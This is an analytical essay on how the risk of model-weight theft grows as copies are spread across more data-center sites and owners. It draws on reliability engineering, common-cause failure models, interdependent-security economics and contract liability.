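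The table depends on the strong assumption that a warning reaches every site quickly, including sites with other owners, and that each site knows how to respond. Even then, catching one attacker does not stop the others, so if ten separate groups each try a different site, the risk again follows the series rule.

### New attacks or diverted ones

In the contest models, whether a new site attracts attacks or only diverts them from other sites depends on how the stakes compare. In Kovenock and Roberson's auction contest, if the stake is r times the prize and r is at least the number of sites, each site faces an attack with probability 1/r, however many other sites there are. When r is 49, the chance of an attack somewhere rises from 20.4% with ten sites to 22.4% with eleven, and the whole increase comes from attacks on the new site.

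If r is less than n, an attack is certain and each site is the target with probability 1/n, so adding a site diverts attacks from the others without making an attack more likely. The risk of theft still rises, because the operator more often decides that defending so many sites isn't worth it. With a stake five times the prize, the operator leaves the whole fleet undefended 50% of the time at ten sites and 55% of the time at eleven, and the risk of theft rises from 75% to 77%.

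Attacks can also move between defenders. In one of Paarporn and Marden's examples, two defenders face a common attacker, and one of them can gain by giving up part of what the attacker is fighting for, because the attacker then turns to the other. Throwing away its own budget never helps. (*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* calls a related game among separate owners, in which the attacker goes for the least protected, the weakest target game.)

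A real fleet probably gets some attacks of each kind. Suppose attackers make three attempts a year against ten equal sites, each attempt has the same 2% chance of success, and adding an eleventh site has a 30% chance of prompting a fourth attempt. The eleventh site then raises the annual risk from 5.9% to 6.4%. That increase is about a third of what the series rule predicts. Nobody outside the attackers' organisations is likely to know whether 30% is the right figure.

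## Faults that sites and regions share

The example fleet's 18.3% risk assumes that breaches at different sites are independent. In a real fleet, the same engineers tend to write the software for every site, and the same administrators tend to hold the passwords. One stolen credential can give access to machines at many sites. In 2023, intruders used a single stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at more than twenty organisations. Shared faults change both the fleet's risk and the amount an eleventh site adds to it.

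### How far the risk can move

Suppose an operator knows each site's own breach chance but not how often breaches coincide. The fleet's risk then lies somewhere in the range

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≤ R ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

and never above 1. It can't be lower than the largest pᵢ, because a thief gets the weights in every year that the worst site falls. It can't be higher than the sum, because every year with a theft contains at least one breach and the sum counts all of them.

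Over a thousand years, each of the ten sites in the running fleet would be breached in about 20 of those years. If all ten were always breached in the same 20 years, the yearly chance of theft would be 2%. If no two were ever breached in the same year, the breaches would be spread over 200 years and the chance would be 20%. If breaches were independent, they would be spread over about 183 years and the chance would be about 18%, close to the maximum. A 20% chance is quite possible, since a single group of thieves might stop once it had a copy.

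Shared software, administrators and credentials push the risk towards the bottom of the range, because one fault can then expose every site at once, and a thief who can already take ten copies gains nothing from an eleventh. At the lower end of the range, the minimum rule is correct.

All this assumes that each site's own risk stays fixed, but a real change to a fleet may alter it. Suppose the ten sites start to use one central login system, and a flaw in it lets attackers into all of them in 1% of years. If nothing else improves, the fleet's risk rises from 18.3% to 19.1%. If the new system also halves each site's local risk, each site still has a total risk of about 2%, but the fleet's risk falls to 10.5%. Sharing a system therefore reduces the fleet's risk of theft only if it removes enough local faults to make up for the new shared one.

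### Fleet-wide, regional and local faults

A more realistic model has faults at three levels. In any year, a fleet-wide fault opens every site with probability g, a regional fault opens every site in one region with probability h, and a local fault opens a single site with probability l. If these faults occur independently of each other, the chance of theft is

R = 1 − (1 − g) × ∏ over regions [(1 − h) × ∏ over sites in the region (1 − l)]

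where ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. This is the series rule again, applied to separate faults instead of separate sites.

Let g be 1%, and let h and l each be 0.5%. Each site alone then has a risk of about 2%, as before. A fleet of ten sites, with two in each of five regions, has a risk of 8.2%.

| Running fleet | Complete sharing | Three levels of fault | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
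| ten sites at 2% | 2% | 8.2% | 18.3% |
| plus an eleventh at 2%, in an existing region | 2% | 8.6% | 19.9% |
| plus an eleventh at 2%, in a new region | 2% | 9.1% | 19.9% |
| plus an eleventh at 5%, in an existing region | 5% | 11.4% | 22.4% |
| plus a new region of three sites at 2% | 2% | 10.0% | 23.1% |

(In the fourth row, the extra risk at the 5% site is all local.)

A new site in an existing region adds 0.46 percentage points. A new region with one site adds 0.92, twice as much, because the region has its own local staff, network and management systems, any of which can fail. Further sites in that region add a little under half a point each.

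The same ten sites would have a risk of 6.3% if they were all in one region and 10.4% if each had its own. An operator worried only about theft would therefore put them all in one region. But one flood or power failure could then stop the whole service, and avoiding that is a large part of the reason for having several regions. Putting the sites together might also raise h, if more people needed access to the region's systems.

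The ten local faults together add more to the fleet's risk than the fleet-wide fault does. Removing all ten would lower the risk from 8.2% to 3.5%, while removing the fleet-wide fault would lower it only to 7.2%. Somebody who inspected one site would miss this and call the fleet-wide fault the main problem, because it makes up half of each site's own risk. The shared system is still the best place to start, because effort on the local faults has to be divided among ten of them. With the exponential formula, one unit of effort on the fleet-wide fault cuts the fleet's risk by 0.59 points, compared with 0.29 for a unit spent on one site's local fault.

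If effort costs the same everywhere, a planner would reduce the chance of each separate fault to about c/V. The example fleet has one fleet-wide fault, five regional faults and ten local faults, so the planner accepts a total risk of about 16c/V. Adding a site to an existing region raises that risk by c/V, and adding a new region with one site raises it by 2c/V. If V is a thousand times c, these increases are 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points.

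### Common-cause failures

Reliability engineers have studied shared faults for decades, mostly in nuclear power. They call them common-cause failures and look for anything that might make several components fail together, such as a common design, the same maintenance crew or the same damp room. A report from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes grouping components by these similarities as a key step in the analysis. It also discusses how to treat causes that affect more than one reactor unit, a question much like whether a fault can affect more than one region.

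The simplest of their models, the beta-factor model, attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a cause that all the components share. The rest are independent. For a fleet whose sites each have a breach chance p, this gives

R = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Share of breaches with a common cause (β) | Ten sites at 2% | Added by an eleventh site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3% | 1.6 points |
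| 10% | 16.8% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 10.5% | 0.9 points |
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.2 points |
| 100% | 2% | 0 |

Engineers usually worry about common causes because they defeat backups. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps that each fail to start 2% of the time, and either is enough. If they fail independently, both fail 0.04% of the time. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause (a β of 10%), both fail 0.23% of the time, nearly six times as often. For two sites that each hold the weights and each have a 2% chance of being breached, the same β lowers the chance that at least one is breached from 3.96% to 3.76%.

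According to the NRC report, uncertainties in the method can lead analysts to overstate the potential for common-cause failure. For a reactor, this error is cautious because it makes the pumps look less reliable than they are. A fleet operator who made the same mistake, with each site's risk held fixed, would underestimate the chance of theft.

The alpha-factor model is more detailed. It records what fraction of failure events involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. In the three-level fleet, about 59% of events open one site, 29% open two and 12% open all ten, so the average event opens 2.35 sites. When risks are small, this average is nearly all the operator needs, because

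R ≈ np / (average number of sites that one event opens)

For the running fleet, this gives 20% divided by 2.35, or 8.5%; the exact figure is 8.2%. An average of one gives the top of the range, and an average of ten gives the bottom.

An operator could roughly estimate the average from near misses. Whenever staff find a flaw or catch an intruder, they could ask how many sites the same flaw or method would have opened. The estimate would be uncertain, since the faults they catch may differ from the ones a capable thief would use.

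An operator also can't learn much about a new site from past averages without knowing what caused the events. A new building adds people a thief could bribe, but it may not add any new software. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses a version of the alpha-factor model that explicitly includes the causes of failure. A similar breakdown by cause for a fleet would let the operator change only the part of the estimate that a new site affects.

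### A new site as a way in

The three-level model assumes that the chance of the fleet-wide fault doesn't depend on the number of sites. A new site could raise that chance by giving attackers another route to the systems that all the sites share. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) gives the example of hackers who use one organisation's weak network to reach a better-protected network connected to it. La's model separates direct attacks on a target from indirect ones that come through its neighbours.

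For model weights, the indirect route matters only when the first intrusion doesn't reach the weights. A thief who gets into only the eleventh site's office network or maintenance accounts might use them to enter the central management system, and from there reach a copy elsewhere.

If a careless eleventh site in an existing region raises g from 1% to 2%, the fleet's risk goes up by 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.46. The route into the shared systems therefore adds about twice as much risk as the new copy itself. An office that held no weights would add 0.9 points if it raised g by the same amount, and counting copies would miss that risk.

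Before connecting a new site, the operator can assume an attacker controls it and test what the attacker could reach from there. If nothing at the site can change the shared systems, g should stay close to its old value.

### Kunreuther and Heal's airlines

Economists have also studied how shared danger affects willingness to pay for protection. The best-known model is in *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002), published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but it doesn't screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had travelled in a bag from Malta through Frankfurt to London, and nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London.

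In the two-airline version, an airline that doesn't screen has a chance p of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a chance q of passing one to the other airline. Losing a plane costs L, and screening costs c. Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. These probabilities are far too high for real flights, but they make the effect easy to see.

If the other airline screens, screening costs 185 and prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worthwhile. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that its bag will destroy the plane anyway. Screening then prevents an expected loss of only

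p × L × (1 − q) = 180

which is less than it costs. There are therefore two Nash equilibria. In one, both airlines screen and each pays 185. In the other, neither does and each expects to lose 280.

A plane can blow up only once, so protection against one bomb is worth less when another may be on board. Likewise, under the series rule, effort at one site helped only in years when no other site was breached.

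With more participants, the result depends on how the damage spreads. A bomb destroys only one plane, so as the number of airlines grows, each one's incentive to screen never drops below about 37% of what it would be if that airline operated alone. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so the amount an owner would pay for protection falls towards zero as the network grows. With the same p and q, an airline among ten unprotected ones would pay up to 181 for protection, while a computer owner among ten would pay only up to 77.

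Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, let the participants differ and found that one participant's choice can sometimes change everyone else's, an effect they call tipping. In the computer version of their example, two owners each face a 10% direct risk of losing 1,000, and protection costs each of them 85. A third owner is much more likely to infect the others. Protection is worth only 45 to each of the first two owners while nobody has it, but 90 once the third owner invests, so they then invest too.

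The change can also happen in steps. If one of the two owners had a cost of 95 instead of 85, the other would invest first. That would raise the value of protection for the remaining owner to 100, so it would invest too. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) later showed that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade.

### When the first breach is already a total loss

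In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, each airline stands to lose its own planes, whereas the sites in a fleet share a single loss. A breach at any site therefore does the full damage without having to spread. Their closest example is bankruptcy, where one division's losses close the whole firm. They cite Barings, a British bank destroyed by a single trader in its Singapore branch.

Suppose each of ten sites has its own manager, who would bear the full loss L from a theft at any site. Each site has a 2% risk of theft, which protection would remove completely. If the other nine sites have protection, a manager will pay up to 2% of L for it. If none of them does, the weights have a 16.6% chance of leaking from another site anyway, so the manager will pay only up to 1.67% of L. Tipping can therefore happen only if protection costs between 1.67% and 2% of L.

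A different problem arises over a much wider range of costs. If nobody has protection, each manager expects to lose 18.3% of L, so all ten would gain by protecting every site at any cost up to that amount, but no manager acting alone would pay more than 2%. Above 2%, persuading one manager to go first wouldn't help, because the others would still find protection too expensive. At these risk levels, tipping seems much less important for model weights than for the airlines. It matters more when sites are very insecure. With a 20% risk at each of the ten sites, tipping is possible at any cost between 2.7% and 20% of L.

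A common loss also removes one of the usual defences. In *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022) explain that connected firms can work together to remove the sources of risk, or each firm can deal with its own risks and guard its links to its partners, as a shop does when it tests meat from its suppliers. Guarded links between sites can stop an intruder from moving through a fleet, which helps to keep g low, but they can't protect the weights from a breach at a neighbouring site.

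### One kind of system or several

If a single flaw can open every site, an obvious response is to run different systems at different sites. Computer security specialists argued about this in 2003, when most of the world's personal computers ran Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, warned that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) summarises the reasoning that when an attack on one platform spreads through a network, people on other platforms escape it. It also points out that the trade group that published *CyberInsecurity* had close ties to Microsoft's competitors.

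In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) compared uniform software to farming a single crop, which takes more and more energy and fertiliser to sustain. The article was one side of a printed debate with Dave Aucsmith over whether software monocultures exist and what they might lead to.

Critics replied that other systems have flaws too. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes one, Gartenberg, who noted that 16 of 29 official security advisories in one year involved Linux or other open-source products. He expected attackers to turn to any alternative that became popular. In a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Florian Weimer (2003) wanted companies to spend enough on protecting a uniform system before taking on the cost of running several.

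For a fleet that holds one secret in many places, the critics have the stronger argument. Suppose each kind of system has a 1% chance per year, independent of the other kinds, of a flaw that lets attackers into every site using it. With m kinds in the fleet, the chance that at least one has such a flaw in a given year is 1 − 0.99ᵐ.

| Kinds of system in the fleet | Chance that a flaw opens some site | Chance that flaws open every site in the same year |
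|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |

Geer and colleagues' argument concerns the last column, which is the right one for an attack that tries to shut down the whole service, but the middle column matters for theft. In the three-level fleet, giving each of the five regions its own kind of system would raise the risk of theft from 8.2% to 11.8%.

Each kind of system in the fleet guards a full copy of the weights, so someone who wants them has as much reason to study a system that runs at one site as one that runs at nine. This weakens a possible argument for variety, that rare systems attract fewer attackers. If the chance of a flaw were proportional to the number of sites using a system, two kinds of system would have a 0.5% chance each, and the total would stay at about 1%. That may be roughly right for ordinary crime, since a flaw in a popular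 system exposes more victims.

Using different systems also divides the people who look for flaws. The ten testing teams described under total effort had a 10.7% chance of all missing a given flaw. If five teams worked on each of two systems, that chance would rise to 32.8% for each system. With one serious flaw per system every ten years, the yearly risk would rise from 1.1% to 6.4%, a much larger increase than the doubling in the table. An operator could hire ten more teams, but the money might do more good if spent on a single system.

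Variety helps when a thief has to get through every product. Suppose two suppliers' products each have an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. If half the sites use one and half use the other, the fleet's risk from these flaws is about 2%. If every site layers one product behind the other, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The safest arrangement against theft is therefore to layer different products within each site and use the same combination at every site.

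There is still one good argument for having two kinds of site. If engineers discover a serious flaw before they can fix it, the operator can turn off the affected half of the fleet and keep serving some customers from the rest. An operator with a uniform fleet has to shut down the whole service or leave the weights exposed. Having two kinds therefore makes a quick shutdown easier to accept, though it is hard to say whether this benefit would make up for the extra flaws.

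Some variety is also possible within a single product. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt vindicated three years later by Microsoft's plans for Windows Vista. Vista, then close to release, would arrange parts of its code differently in memory on each computer, so an attack that worked on one might fail on the next. If such an attack succeeds one time in a hundred, a thief who knows of a flaw and tries once at each of ten sites has a 9.6% chance of getting into at least one, instead of near certainty. A thief who can try a thousand servers is almost sure to get in somewhere, unless the failed attempts crash enough programs for the staff to notice.

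## Sites run by different organisations

A commercial fleet may combine a developer's own data centers with sites run by a cloud company and sites run by a local host under contract. Each operator decides how much to spend on security by weighing the cost against its own loss from a theft, and those losses can differ widely.

Suppose a developer, a cloud company and a local host each run one site, and would lose 1,000c, 50c and 20c respectively if the weights were stolen. Considering only its own loss, each owner would stop adding effort once its site's yearly breach chance fell to 0.1%, 2% and 5% respectively. The candidate for the running fleet's eleventh site, with its 5% breach chance, could therefore be a competent host that has less to lose.

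### What each owner would choose

Varian predicts these choices from each owner's benefit-cost ratio, which is its stake divided by its cost per unit of effort. Here the ratios are 1,000, 50 and 20.

Under total effort, the owner with the highest ratio supplies all the effort. The developer supplies 6.9 units, which reduces the risk to 0.1%. The other two owners would each stop at a higher risk, so they contribute nothing. A planner who counted all three stakes would aim for 0.09%. The shortfall is small because one owner bears nearly all the loss. If ten owners each had a stake of 50c, their combined effort would reduce the risk only to 2%, while a planner would reduce it to 0.2%.

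The owner who does the work may also be the one with higher costs. If the cloud company could supply effort at half the developer's cost, its ratio of benefit to cost would still be only 100, below the developer's, so the developer would still do all the work.

Under the minimum rule, the owner with the lowest ratio, here the host, sets the fleet's level of protection. The host stops at 3.0 units of effort, and the others gain nothing by doing more, so the fleet's risk is 5%. A planner would choose 5.9 units at every site, which would reduce the risk to 0.28%. The risk could also be much higher than 5%, because any common level of effort between zero and 3.0 units is a Nash equilibrium. If every other owner contributes 1 unit, an owner who contributes 2 wastes the extra unit, and one who contributes less than 1 lowers protection for the whole fleet.

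The series rule gives each owner some reason to protect its own site unless another site is certain to be breached. In the best equilibrium, the three sites have breach chances of about 0.1%, 2.1% and 5.1%, and the fleet's risk is 7.2%. The developer has most of the stake, but the strong security at its own site does little to protect it.

Varian writes that under best shot only the owner with the highest ratio contributes, which is too strong when the ratios are fairly close. An owner can add to somebody else's effort under total effort, but under best shot it has to pay for a stronger defence from scratch. If a cloud company with a stake of 50c already provides a defence that fails 2% of the time, any owner with a stake below about 340c would rather rely on it than build its own.

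### Adding an owner

Separate ownership can change how much risk an eleventh site adds. The table starts with ten owners. Each runs one site and would lose 50c from a theft anywhere in the fleet. Where there are several equilibria, the table shows the safest.

| Rule | Ten owners | Plus an owner with a stake of 50c | Plus a host with a stake of 20c | One planner for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
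| total effort | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| minimum rule | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| series rule | 22.5% | 25.2% | 29.4% | 2.0% |

Under the series rule, adding the host raises the chance of a leak by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 when the other ten sites stayed at a 2% breach chance. Because the weights may leak from another site anyway, the host reduces its own breach chance only to 6.6% instead of 5%, and the ten existing owners let theirs rise from 2.5% to 2.8%.

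The fleet's risk could be higher if the owners believed in the minimum rule. The ten existing owners would then see no point in staying safer than the host and would let the breach risk at each of their sites rise to 5%. If breaches were in fact independent, the fleet's risk would be 43%.

### Who moves first

Owners don't always choose at the same time. A developer may announce its plans before a host signs a contract, and the order can matter.

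Under total effort, an owner that moves first can leave the work to somebody else. Suppose a developer with a stake of 300c and a cloud company with a stake of 50c share the job of testing the serving software. If they choose simultaneously, the developer does all the testing and the risk is 0.33%. If the developer can first commit to doing none, the cloud company tests until the risk is 2%. The developer's expected loss is then 6c, compared with 6.7c for doing the testing and bearing the remaining risk. Varian shows that taking turns never makes a total-effort system more reliable and can make it less so. He advises that the owner with the lower ratio of stake to cost move first, because the other owner then has nobody to leave the work to.

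A developer with a stake of 1,000c would do the testing even if it moved first, because leaving it to the cloud company would cost the developer 20c. Moving first shifts the testing to the other company only if the commitment not to test is believable, and a developer that still employs testers will be tempted to use them.

Under the minimum rule, having the owners move in turn removes the worse equilibria and leaves only the best one, in which the least interested owner sets the level. The owner who moves first knows that the others will match its effort up to the level they want themselves, so it has no reason to settle for a worse outcome. For the developer, cloud company and host, this rules out any risk above 5% but doesn't bring it below 5%.

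### Five games of protection and insurance

Grossklags and colleagues add a second choice to Varian's models. Their participants can buy protection, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, or self-insurance, which makes a successful attack less costly. Owner i's payoff is

Uᵢ = M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) − b·eᵢ − k·sᵢ

M is what the owner starts with, p is the chance of an attack (elsewhere, p is the chance of a breach), and L is the loss if the attack succeeds. The owner chooses a level of protection eᵢ and a level of self-insurance sᵢ, both between 0 and 1, at unit prices b and k. (The original paper uses c for k.) H is the chance that the attack fails, which differs from game to game. N is the number of owners.

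| Game | H for owner i | Separate owners | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| total effort | average protection | protect if pL > bN and insurance is very expensive | everyone protects if b is below pL and k |
| weakest link | lowest protection | many possible common levels, or everyone insures | everyone protects fully if b is below pL and k |
| best shot | highest protection | disputed | one owner protects, unless b > kN |
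| weakest target | 0 for the least protected owner, 1 for the rest | choose at random and overspend | one owner stays unprotected |
| weakest target with mitigation | own protection for the least protected owner, 1 for the rest | everyone protects fully if b ≤ k | one owner stays unprotected, unless protecting all is cheaper than insuring one |

In the total-effort game, one owner's full protection raises the average by 1/N. This saves that owner pL/N and costs b, so a selfish owner without insurance protects only if pL > bN. A planner counts every owner's saving, and so would have each owner protect if pL > b.

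Suppose an attack would cost an unprotected owner 100 on average, and full protection costs 9.5. With ten owners, each saves 10 by protecting its own site, so they all do. With eleven, each would save only 9.1, so none do. Opening the eleventh site therefore takes the whole fleet from full protection to none. A planner would protect all eleven sites, because each owner would then spend 9.5 instead of expecting to lose 100.

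The collapse is this abrupt only because each unit of protection in the model reduces risk by as much as the one before. Under the exponential formula, ten owners with stakes of 50c whose protection depends on their average effort would accept a risk of 20%, and eleven would accept 22%.

In the weakest-link game, insurance gives the owners a way out. If protection costs 15 and full insurance costs 40, with the same expected loss of 100, each owner prefers to match the others only while the lowest level of protection is above

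(100 − 40) / (100 − 15) = 71%

Below that level, everyone stops protecting and buys insurance instead. One defector is enough to cause this collapse, so it becomes more likely with each added owner, much as risk under the series rule grows with each added site.

The published result for best shot is doubtful. Grossklags and colleagues find no equilibrium with protection, because owners would "endlessly oscillate" between protecting and leaving it to others. But suppose one owner protects fully at a price of 15 and the rest do nothing. The protector would pay 40 if it switched to insurance and expect to lose 100 if it did neither, so it keeps protecting. The others are already safe for free, so they have no reason to change. One protector with free riders is therefore a Nash equilibrium whenever the price of protection, b, is below both the price of insurance, k, and the expected loss, pL.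 Grossklags and colleagues show only that no equilibrium has all owners doing the same thing, and that owners who all readjust at once could keep switching indefinitely. In practice, the owners' problem is agreeing on who pays for protection.

### What insurance could mean for stolen weights

The standard example of self-insurance is a backup, which cannot make a stolen file secret again.

A developer could still reduce its loss from a theft in other ways. It could keep its newest model off the riskier sites, so that a thief there would get an older one. It could also have a successor nearly ready, which would limit the commercial damage but not the harm a thief could do with the stolen model.

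A host's insurance would most likely be a contract clause that caps what it owes after a theft. The clause lowers the host's own stake but leaves the theft just as harmful to the others. If it cut the host's stake from 20c to 10c, the host would let its site's breach chance rise from 5% to 10%. Insurance doesn't directly hurt other players in Grossklags and colleagues' games, but in a fleet it can weaken the host's incentive to protect its site, which is all that protects the others.

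### When owners protect too much

Separate owners don't always spend too little. In the weakest-target game, the attacker always succeeds against the least protected owner and leaves the others alone, so each owner wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected of the others. No fixed set of choices is stable, so in equilibrium the owners choose their level of protection at random.

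With ten owners, an expected loss of 100, a price of 100 for full protection, and no insurance, the equilibrium formulas imply that the owners together spend 900 on protection and still expect to lose 100, because one of them is always the least protected. An eleventh owner raises the spending to 1,000. A planner would leave one owner unprotected and give the rest a token amount of protection, so the expected loss would still be 100 but almost nothing would be spent on protection.

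With mitigation, the attacker still picks the least protected owner, but that owner's protection can now stop the attack. If protection costs 15 and insurance 40, ten separate owners all protect fully, for 150 in total. A planner would insure one owner for 40 and let it take the attacks. (The preprint gives two conflicting formulas for this game. Its definition of H makes an attack on the least protected owner more likely to succeed as protection rises, while its payoff formula makes it less likely. Only the payoff formula fits the paper's description and results.)

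Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, found similar waste when the attacker can see how often each target is guarded and strikes the least guarded one. If ten owners each have a target worth 50 that costs 10 to guard, they all guard constantly, spending 100 in total to prevent a single loss of 50. A single planner would guard nothing in this case, and would guard everything only if one target were worth more than the cost of guarding all ten.

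These models assume that an owner is unharmed when the thief goes elsewhere. For stolen weights that is mostly false, since the developer loses the same secret whichever site the thief picks. But some losses, such as blame, a cancelled contract or a penalty, fall only on the owner of the breached site. A host that cares mainly about these losses will want to be safer than its neighbours. The developer would probably welcome this competition, because it raises protection at the weakest site. In the ten-owner example, the least protected owner has on average 47% of full protection.

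Lou and colleagues also simulated networks of 64 targets, divided among varying numbers of defenders, in which damage from a successful attack spread along each link with a set probability. When damage rarely spread, separate defenders overspent, and the results were worst when every target had its own defender. When damage spread easily, separate defenders underspent, and the results were worst with a moderate number of defenders but came close to the planner's result again with one defender per target. On sections of three real power networks, overspending was more common even when damage spread fairly easily.

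A defender with only one target gains by driving the attacker away, but a defender with several may drive the attacker to another of its own targets.

A fleet that holds model weights resembles the case where damage spreads easily, because a theft from one site harms the owners of all the others. A developer and a few cloud companies, each with several sites, would also count as a moderate number of defenders, so these simulations suggest that underspending is the greater danger. Giving every site its own owner would probably not help as it did in the simulations. That improvement seems to depend on defenders with only one target benefiting when the attacker goes elsewhere, and they benefit very little when every site holds the same secret.

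### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the three rules on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They expected the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under best shot. When participants took turns, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. When participants chose simultaneously, by sealed bid, they made only partial progress toward the ideal. This fits Varian's point that taking turns removes the bad weakest-link equilibria.

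Group size turned out to matter a great deal in the best-known weakest-link experiment, which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to each other. After each round they learned the lowest effort in the group, and each earned

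$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 earned $0.10 if anyone else chose 1.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| groups of 14 to 16 | 72% chose the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| the same groups, with effort free | 96% chose the highest effort by the fifth round |
| the same groups, with the cost restored | 84% chose the lowest effort within five rounds |
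| fixed pairs | 90% chose the highest effort within seven rounds |
| pairs that changed every round | no clear trend |

The students evidently understood the game, since nearly all chose the highest effort when it cost nothing. Crawford blames strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will do. With these payoffs, choosing 7 over 1 gains $0.60 if everyone else chooses 7 and loses $0.60 if anyone chooses 1, so 7 has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. If each of the others is 95% likely to choose 7, that chance is 95% in a pair, 63% in a group of ten and 46% in a group of sixteen.

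By this reasoning, an eleventh owner would make little difference, lowering the chance only from 63% to 60%. The stakes in a fleet are also very different. If protection costs a tenth of what it saves, an owner should protect its site even if there is only an 11% chance that all the others will. Companies, unlike the students, can also talk to each other and sign contracts. The experiment therefore suggests that owners may fail to coordinate when left alone, but it is weaker evidence that they will.

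Later experiments tested ways to help large groups. Riedl and his co-authors let participants choose whom to interact with. High performers excluded low performers in the early rounds, the low performers then raised their effort, and groups of every size reached the best outcome. Participants were 40 to 60% better off than in games without the choice. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus let participants form institutions that could exist and act only by unanimous agreement. Even these weak institutions raised effort substantially.

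Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, had participants bargain over the shared gains instead of splitting them equally. Bargaining improved coordination, even though it could have discouraged effort by making the reward uncertain.

Exclusion is probably the easiest of these to apply to a fleet. A developer can refuse to send the weights to a host, or remove them from a site that falls behind on security. The threat of exclusion is weaker when the host is the only one available in a country where the developer has customers.

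### Liability for the cheapest avoider

A contract can also change what an owner stands to lose. Under total effort, Varian recommends fining the owner who can reduce the risk most cheaply. The fine equals the losses that a failure imposes on everyone else, so that owner acts as if all the losses were its own.

Suppose again that the cloud company can test the shared software at half the developer's cost. Without a fine, the developer does all the testing, spends 6.9c and leaves a risk of 0.1%. If the cloud company is fined 1,020c after a theft, its stake rises to 1,070c. It then spends about 3.8c and cuts the risk to 0.05%.

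(Varian's printed payoff for the fined owner adds the fine when the system fails, where it should subtract it. As printed, the owner would profit from a failure. The condition he derives from it is correct, so this looks like a slip of sign. The same slip appears in his weakest-link example.)

If the payment goes to the other owners, they no longer lose anything from a theft and have no reason to prevent one. This does no harm under total effort, because the owner with the lowest security costs should do all the work anyway. But if the payment exceeds the other owners' losses, they may want the system to fail. Varian also warns that after each failure many claimants would ask for as much as they could get.

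The legal scholar Steven Shavell points out that putting all the liability on the cheapest avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, is right only in special circumstances. Shared testing and monitoring may qualify, but guarding separate buildings doesn't, because the cloud company can't watch the host's doors from its own site, however cheap its guards are.

### A standard of care for every host

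Varian recommends a negligence rule for the weakest-link case. A court, or here a contract, sets a standard of due care, and after a theft an owner pays the others' losses only if it fell short of that standard. Strict liability, which makes an owner pay however careful it was, fails because the owners who receive compensation would stop protecting their own sites, and weakest-link security requires effort at every site.

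Meeting the standard is a Nash equilibrium if the standard is set at the planner's level, which is 5.9 units for the developer, cloud company and host under the minimum rule. A host that falls short faces the whole loss of 1,070c, for which it would want 7.0 units. It therefore raises its effort to the standard and stops there, because further effort brings it no benefit. Other equilibria may remain, but a written standard gives the owners an obvious one to settle on.

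Varian notes that the same argument works for any rule that combines the owners' efforts, including the series rule. Under the series rule, the standard for each site would be a breach chance of about 0.09% instead of 0.28%, because every site adds its own risk.

The threat works only if the host can pay. Meeting the 5.9-unit standard costs the host about 5.9c a year, including its small remaining risk. A host with only 100c to lose in total would ignore the standard, because stopping at a 1% chance of a breach would cost it 5.6c. For the threat to work, the host must have at least about 140c at risk, seven times its own stake. A small local host may not have that much, and a liability cap could reduce a larger host's possible loss to less than 140c.

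Enforcing the standard through inspections takes much smaller penalties. A host that faces no liability saves about 1.9c a year by ignoring the standard and stopping at 5%. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it each year, a penalty of 4c is enough to make compliance cheaper. The developer could instead pay the host 2c a year for meeting the standard. This would be well worth the money, because the developer's own expected loss would fall from 50c to 2.8c if every site met the standard.

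Inspection also doesn't require proof of which site leaked the weights. All the sites hold the same file, so a stolen copy may not reveal its source, and a penalty that depends on finding the breached site may never be paid. An inspector only has to compare a site with the contract. But inspectors can check locks, software versions and staffing more easily than the alertness of guards, so a host may meet the visible part of the standard and skimp on the rest.

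## Which model fits a fleet that holds model weights

None of the rules fits a whole fleet, but most of them fit some part of it.

| Part of the fleet | Rule that fits it best | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|
| full copies of the weights | series rule | more ways to lose them |
| independent layers in front of one copy | total effort | lower risk at that copy |
| testing and monitoring of common software | total effort | lower risk at every site |
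| central logins, keys and management systems | shared faults | more ways to open every site at once |

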